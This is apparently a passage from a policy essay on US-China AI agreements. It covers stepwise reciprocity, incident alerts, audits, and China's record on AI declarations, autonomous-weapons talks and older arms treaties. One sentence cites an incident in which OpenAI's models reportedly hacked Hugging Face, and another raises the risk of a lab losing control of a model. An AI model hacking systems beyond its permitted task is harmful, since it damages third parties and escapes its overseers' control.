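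The example also helps to judge Yuyuantantian's demand for proof. If T is 2, Washington could safely bind itself first as long as Beijing could see it do so, because Beijing would then want to follow. If T is 4, Beijing would do better not to bind itself, so Washington would be making a mistake by going first. The same reasoning applies to Americans who want China to go first.

But the post asked for safety, disclosure and audit rules, not a slowdown. Companies have to spend some money and time on such rules, but the rules would probably not leave the United States anywhere near 0. The demand was therefore easier to meet than its tone suggested, and there would be good reasons to adopt such rules even if China did nothing in return.

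### How small matched steps help

The two governments can reduce the danger of going first by dividing an agreement into steps. Suppose they split the limit in the example into ten equal steps, each worth a tenth of the original points, with T set at 4. A country that cheats on one step gets 0.4 instead of 0.3. Its partner gets 0 instead of the 0.1 it would have had without an agreement, so it loses a tenth of a point rather than a whole one, and it can stop before the next step.

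A side that cheats would also lose the rest of the agreement. It gains 0.1 once, but after its partner stops, it loses 0.2 at every later step because it gets 0.1 instead of 0.3. If the chance of another step always stays above one in three, cheating leaves it worse off on average.

This works only under certain conditions:

- Each side must be able to see whether the other has taken a step before it takes the next one.
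- There should be no known last step. Nothing follows the last one, so both sides would cheat on it. Knowing this, they would have less reason to cooperate on the step before, and the agreement could unravel from the end.
- No single step can be decisive. If a few months of hidden work could give one country a lasting lead, the threat to stop cooperating afterwards would come too late.

The last condition is the least likely to hold for frontier models, and this is the strongest objection to relying on small steps alone. Small steps are better suited to building the trust and inspection methods that a larger limit would need.

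China and the United States already take matching steps in trade. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes how Washington eased some chip controls while China suspended its rare-earth controls until November 2026. The end date let Beijing withdraw its concession without breaking a promise. In September the two governments said they would keep working on tariff cuts covering roughly $30 billion of goods, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They had not completed those cuts when the leaders left Shenzhen, so even simple exchanges can take a long time.

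Amodei proposed at the UN Security Council in September that governments start with small AI agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to check each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. The United States and China have instead started with an alert channel between the two of them.

The channel also has a first-mover problem, because a government that reports an accident reveals a weakness to its rival and may embarrass one of its leading companies, while a government that stays silent learns from the report and gives nothing back. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent wants each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. The governments could make that easier by agreeing in advance on what counts as serious, so that a report would be routine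 and not an admission of failure. They could start with incidents that are already public, such as the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July, and each say whether it would have sent an alert.

Audits would be a good next step. Once the American companies have hired their auditors, Washington could publish a summary of what the auditors examined and found, without model weights or trade secrets. Beijing could publish the same for a similar number of Chinese companies, including tests for cyber and biological misuse. Washington would go first by a few weeks, with audits it already plans, and would soon learn whether Beijing was willing to match them.

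## What China has signed and refused in practice

Beijing's past choices are some guide to whether it would match an American step on audits. China has joined some AI agreements that lacked a UN forum, equal development rights and an end to chip export controls, and refused others, so it has not treated these terms as preconditions. The table lists the main cases, with older treaties for comparison. For the older treaties, the last column gives the nearest equivalent to China's conditions on AI.

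| Text | Legal force | China's choice | Conditions unmet at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Binding, with inspections | Signed 1993, ratified 1997 | An end to Western controls on chemical exports |
| Nuclear test ban treaty, 1996 | Binding, but not in force | Signed 1996, not ratified | Deep cuts by the larger nuclear powers |
| Three-way nuclear talks, proposed 2020 | Talks only | Refused | Deep cuts by the larger nuclear powers |
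| Military AI document, The Hague, February 2023 | Political | Endorsed | UN forum, chip controls |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Political | Endorsed | UN forum, chip controls |
| Military AI document, Seoul, September 2024 | Political | Declined | UN forum, chip controls |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Political | Affirmed | UN forum, chip controls |
| UN cybercrime convention, opened October 2025 | Binding once in force | Signed | Chip controls |
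| Military AI document, A Coruña, February 2026 | Political | Declined | UN forum, chip controls |
| Protocol on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Would have been binding | Reportedly willing | Chip controls |

### Bletchley and the nuclear statement

The United States widened its chip controls on 17 October 2023, and Xi announced the 2023 Initiative the next day. Two weeks later, China joined the Bletchley Declaration at a summit that Britain had organised outside the UN. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed the declaration, according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety Bletchley Declaration* (2023), a Reuters report. China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, told the summit that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size.

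The Bletchley Declaration was easy to endorse. The UK government (2023) described it as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of the most advanced AI and of the need for governments to work together. China attended the next summit in the series, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not join a more specific statement in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on defining the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. At both summits, the UN had no role and the chip controls were in force, so those conditions alone cannot explain why China joined only the first statement.

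In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed the need for humans to control "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). An official Chinese summary made the same point, Dawn reported. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never said this before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

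Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) noted that the White House acknowledged the two sides still disagreed about export controls. When the United States extended those controls sixteen days after the Lima meeting, China retaliated by banning mineral exports but did not withdraw the nuclear statement.

The statement required little of either side, because neither was about to give a machine control of its nuclear weapons. A year later, the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution. China did not, though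 it may have abstained.

### Three summits on military AI

China has been less cooperative at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring together governments, companies and researchers. Each summit has produced a document for governments to endorse. The documents are not enforceable and mostly contain common-sense commitments, such as keeping military AI within international law, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*.

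At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, Chinese diplomat Tan Jian told governments to work through the UN and to oppose the pursuit of "absolute military advantage" through AI. China then endorsed the summit's document, although it was produced outside the UN. The United States endorsed both that document and the next summit's, issued in Seoul in September 2024, but China declined to endorse the second. Chinese officials do not appear to have published a detailed objection.

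In February 2026, China and the United States both declined to endorse a joint declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain. It was the third such document. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, more than 50 countries endorsed the first and more than 60 the second, while 40 had endorsed the third three weeks after the summit. A later list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, including Pakistan, which usually sides with Beijing. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, says tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate, but that would hardly explain China's choice. The Chinese delegate promised openness, inclusiveness and practical cooperation, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military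 AI Responsibility Declaration*, but gave no reason there for refusing a document that creates no obligations.

China refused to sign the Seoul document, but two months later Xi joined Biden in a statement that also dealt with human control of nuclear weapons. Both were political commitments made outside the UN, and the same chip controls were in force both times, so the controls do not explain the different outcomes. The Seoul document was broader. It called for human control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, which could cover software that analyses radar data and warns of an attack, and it also dealt with many other uses of military AI. The Biden–Xi statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have objected to the Seoul document's breadth, or it may have preferred to make such a promise as one of two great powers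 rather than as one of 60 countries in a process that American allies had started.

### Autonomous weapons

China says it would accept a treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. In October 2025 its Foreign Ministry supported negotiating a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". Beijing did not call for such an instrument on military AI as a whole in the arms control white paper it published a month later, so autonomous weapons are an exception. "Mature" has no agreed meaning, so Beijing can decide later whether the conditions have been met.

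China wants the talks to take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Each of its five protocols restricts one type of weapon, such as incendiary bombs or blinding lasers. China has joined all five, as it noted in a working paper for the parties' November 2025 meeting (China, 2025). In December 2021, China gave the CCW's review conference a position paper that its ambassador, Li Song, called the country's first proposal to regulate military AI (Xinhua, 2021).

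What China would ban is much narrower than the subject of the talks. It divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which a treaty would prohibit, and acceptable ones, which it would regulate. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, from a centre for the law of war at the American military academy, West Point, explains that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five of these traits:

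- It is lethal.
- It is fully autonomous, so that no human can intervene.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It has indiscriminate effects, killing and maiming whatever the conditions or targets.
- It learns by itself and develops in ways that humans did not expect.

Suppose an army sends a swarm of drones to search a district and attack any soldiers they find, and an operator can recall them at any time. The swarm would fall outside China's ban because someone can stop it. It would fit the much broader description used by the CCW's expert group, which covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025).

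Few armies would want a weapon with all five traits, because it might attack their own soldiers. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so China's ban would add little to existing law. But the expert group was describing which weapons a treaty should cover, not which it should prohibit, and China would also regulate the weapons it considers acceptable. *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes a journal article's claim that China's definition sets an "extremely high threshold" for legal regulation. The Chinese delegates interviewed for the paper disagreed, because they thought weapons without any human oversight could soon exist, especially in the United States. That is a fair reason to ban such weapons early, but it doesn't justify leaving the recallable swarm out of the ban.

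China's votes at the UN have been cautious. It abstained in November 2023, when a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5 (United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023)), and abstained again in the full Assembly in December 2025. On the same day in 2025, it presumably voted for a broader resolution on military AI, since it neither opposed it nor abstained. That resolution arranged only informal exchanges among governments. In October 2026 the committee called on the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). China did not vote against but may have been one of the nine countries that abstained.

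Abstaining fits Beijing's stated view that the CCW, not the General Assembly, should handle the subject. That view is also convenient, because the CCW decides by consensus and any party can block a rule there.

The CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 came closer to testing whether China would accept binding rules. Most governments wanted to start negotiating a protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused even the word "negotiate", and that the conference settled for telling governments to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status. Governments have until 2028 to do this, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

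China was among the countries that said they supported or would accept a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the fourth day of the conference, but Beijing does not seem to have made it an issue in Geneva.

This account is second-hand and does not specify which weapons China would have let the protocol prohibit. Beijing could also expect Russia to block the talks, so it risked nothing by being willing. Still, China could have used Russia and the United States as cover and said that conditions were not yet mature, but it apparently did not.

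Løvold expects governments that want a treaty to pursue it outside the CCW. Governments did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and China, the United States and Russia joined neither treaty. All three had military reasons to keep the weapons, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of forum mattered to China.

### Cybercrime and the choice of forum

China's record on cybercrime treaties is the best evidence that its preference for the UN affects what it signs. China never joined the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Chinese officials objected that a regional group had written it. They also objected to a clause that lets police obtain some data stored in another country without asking that country's government, if the person entitled to disclose the data consents.

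Russia proposed a UN cybercrime treaty instead, and China backed it. The General Assembly adopted the text without a vote in December 2024. China signed the treaty on 25 October 2025, the day it opened for signature in Hanoi, and presented it as a universal framework. The United States, which had not opposed the text in the Assembly, did not sign that day.

China rejected a European treaty and signed a UN one on the same broad subject, but the two differ in content as well as forum. The UN convention has a clause protecting state sovereignty and lacks the clause on foreign police access that Beijing disliked. China might have signed a European treaty with the UN convention's terms, or refused a UN treaty that kept the police access clause.

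China signed in October 2025, while the US chip controls were in force. That was also the month of China's rare-earth controls and one of the worst months of the trade dispute. If Beijing had a general policy of refusing new legal obligations until Washington lifted the chip controls, it would not have signed.

The convention requires governments to criminalise hacking and certain other acts, preserve electronic evidence and help one another obtain it. Human rights groups warned that governments could use these powers against critics abroad. The duties fall mainly on suspects and on companies that hold data. The convention has no inspectors and barely restricts governments' own hacking programmes. Beijing accepted a treaty that would give its police more help from other countries, which is very different from accepting a limit on its strongest AI models.

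### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most demanding inspection treaty that China has accepted. It bans chemical weapons completely and requires members to declare factories that make or use certain chemicals. Inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague visit the factories to check the declarations. The host may cover equipment or switch off screens unrelated to the treaty to protect a company's trade secrets.

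China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, saying that it wanted a complete ban, and ratified it in April 1997. It did so despite an objection much like the one it now makes about chips. Since 1985, the Australia Group, made up of mostly Western countries, had coordinated controls on exports of chemicals and equipment that could help make weapons. Chinese officials considered these controls discriminatory and argued that members of the convention should not face them, but the group kept the controls in place.

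The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for an AI treaty signed while export controls remain, though the controls on chemicals never threatened China's chemical industry as seriously as the chip controls threaten its AI companies. China also gained a lot from the convention. It made Japan responsible for destroying the chemical weapons its army had left in China in 1945. Its common ceiling of zero, the strictest kind, required the United States and Russia to destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of their own chemical weapons, while China declared former production sites but no stockpile.

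China has hosted hundreds of routine visits under the convention. Members can also demand a more intrusive "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, including a military base, but none has ever done so. Chinese negotiators feared that rivals would abuse these inspections to spy. Americans had similar worries, and a 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. China's record therefore shows that it accepts routine visits to declared factories, but not how it would respond if inspectors came to a secret site because of an accusation.

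### The test ban that China has not ratified

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the same day as the United States. China had carried out its last announced test two months earlier. During the negotiations, Beijing gave up its demand for an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions. It had also wanted on-site inspections to be hard to start, and the final text requires 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council to approve each one.

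The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would lock in an American advantage in test data, because the United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China 45. China's signature shows that it can accept such a disadvantage in principle. But China needed less data than the United States because it was planning a small and fairly simple nuclear force.

Chinese officials say that they support the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and that their legislature is still considering it. That review has lasted 30 years, and most outside analysts think Beijing is waiting for Washington to ratify the treaty, which the US Senate rejected in 1999. China has never announced American ratification as a condition but has behaved as if it were one. On AI it has done almost the reverse, constantly criticising US chip controls while going ahead with talks and declarations.

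China and the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither was willing to ratify it before the other. Even so, both largely kept to its limit, and neither announced another nuclear test for almost three decades after signing. An informal limit like this would be harder to keep on AI, because earthquake sensors around the world can detect all but very small nuclear explosions, and nothing similar exists for detecting the training of a model.

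### Why China refuses three-way nuclear talks

In 2020, the first Trump administration invited China to join its nuclear arms talks with Russia. China refused, saying that the two larger powers had far more weapons and should cut first. That July, Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said China would gladly join if the United States came down to the Chinese level, but that he knew this would not happen. Trump raised the idea of three-way talks again in August 2025, and Beijing called it neither reasonable nor realistic.

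Fu's condition is a real precondition, because China has stayed out of three-way talks while the larger powers have not met it. But China has held official talks on AI with the United States, in May 2024 and September 2026, without getting any relief from chip controls in return.

China and the United States held two-way consultations on nuclear arms control in November 2023. Beijing suspended them in July 2024, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. A dispute over Taiwan might therefore interrupt the AI dialogue too, even if no dispute over chips has done so.

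If Fu's nuclear standard were applied to AI, the leader in the earlier example, with 100 units of computing power, would have to give up 80 before the follower, with 20, agreed to discuss limits. The follower could keep building in the meantime, as China has done with nuclear weapons. China's arsenal grew from about 320 warheads in 2020 to at least 600 in 2025, according to outside estimates. The United States had about 18 times as many warheads as China when Fu spoke and about nine times as many five years later, mostly because of China's growth rather than American cuts.

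No Chinese official seems to have applied this argument to AI, and in several ways it fits AI badly:

- China says it needs only enough nuclear weapons to strike back after an attack. A small force can do that, so China can afford to stay behind. It does not want to stay behind in AI, and a weaker AI system may offer no similar protection against a stronger one.
- Governments can roughly count warheads and agree on who has more. In AI the answer depends on the measure. The United States has far more computing power, but the best Chinese models are close to the best American ones.
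- A nuclear power with 600 warheads cannot accidentally build the most dangerous weapon in the world. A company slightly behind the frontier could lose control of a model before the leader does, so cuts by the leader alone would not remove the danger.
- Nuclear cuts take years, and waiting for them changes little in any one month. If AI is improving quickly, a follower that refuses to talk may find that the leader has moved out of reach, or that both have built systems they cannot control.

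China hides details of its nuclear forces partly because they are small, and an enemy that knew where they were might be able to destroy them. Part of this reasoning applies to AI chips. A country with few chips has less reason to fear that inspectors would expose it to a first strike, but it might fear that Washington would use a count of its chips to decide which supplies to cut off.

### When China accepts binding duties and inspections

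China has made some political commitments on AI even though its conditions were unmet. It joined at Bletchley and in Lima without a UN forum or any change to chip controls, but declined in Seoul and A Coruña under the same circumstances. The wording of the texts and the other parties involved probably explain more of this difference than China's three general conditions do.

In binding treaties, equal treatment seems to matter more to China than an end to export controls. The chemical weapons ban and the cybercrime convention both applied the same rules to every member, and China had a full part in writing them. China also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, although that treaty treats countries with and without nuclear weapons very differently. It put China in the privileged group, so China has insisted on "equal rights" more firmly when inequality would hurt it.

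China is most willing to propose treaties that suit its existing policy. It has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and in 2024 it proposed a treaty in which all five recognised nuclear powers would make the same promise. It also co-wrote the draft treaty on weapons in space, which has no detailed inspection system. The United States has tended to reject such proposals, so China has rarely had to show that it would accept the duties it recommends. The United States also chooses treaties according to its interests, and it too has left the test ban unratified and declined the 2026 military AI document.

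China's willingness to admit inspectors depends largely on what they would see. It admits them to civilian chemical plants and, under an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, to civilian nuclear sites that it has put forward. It has accepted no comparable inspections of its nuclear arsenal. It has also called for an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States blocked such a system in 2001, so China's willingness to accept those inspections has not been tested.

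An AI laboratory would fall partly on each side of this line. Most of the leading Chinese laboratories belong to private companies and sell services to the public, as chemical plants sell their products. But a model that can find flaws in foreign computer systems has obvious military value, and the state may treat it as a secret. An inspector with full access to a model could also copy its weights and leave with the whole model, which is impossible with a chemical plant. Visits to count chips or test a model's answers would therefore be closer to what China already accepts than visits that give inspectors full access to the model.

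### Limits of the record

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 although its conditions were unmet, so unmet conditions do not always keep it out of AI commitments. But its political commitments cannot show what it would do if a treaty limited its own AI models, because nobody has offered it one. The declarations it joined did not require it to delay a model, switch off chips or admit foreigners to its laboratories, so even a government with firm preconditions might sign them.

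The cases are also too few to separate one cause from another. Chip controls were in force throughout the period of the AI declarations, so no case shows how China would have acted without them. The refusals came after some of the endorsements, which might mean Beijing has become more selective, though its reported willingness in Geneva suggests otherwise.

China was in a different position when it joined the older treaties. In the 1990s it was poorer, wanted to join international institutions, and was rebuilding its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Ratifying the chemical weapons ban helped it look like a responsible power. It now has more influence and less need of approval. It also has more to lose from a strict limit on AI, because AI matters more to its economy and armed forces than chemical weapons did.
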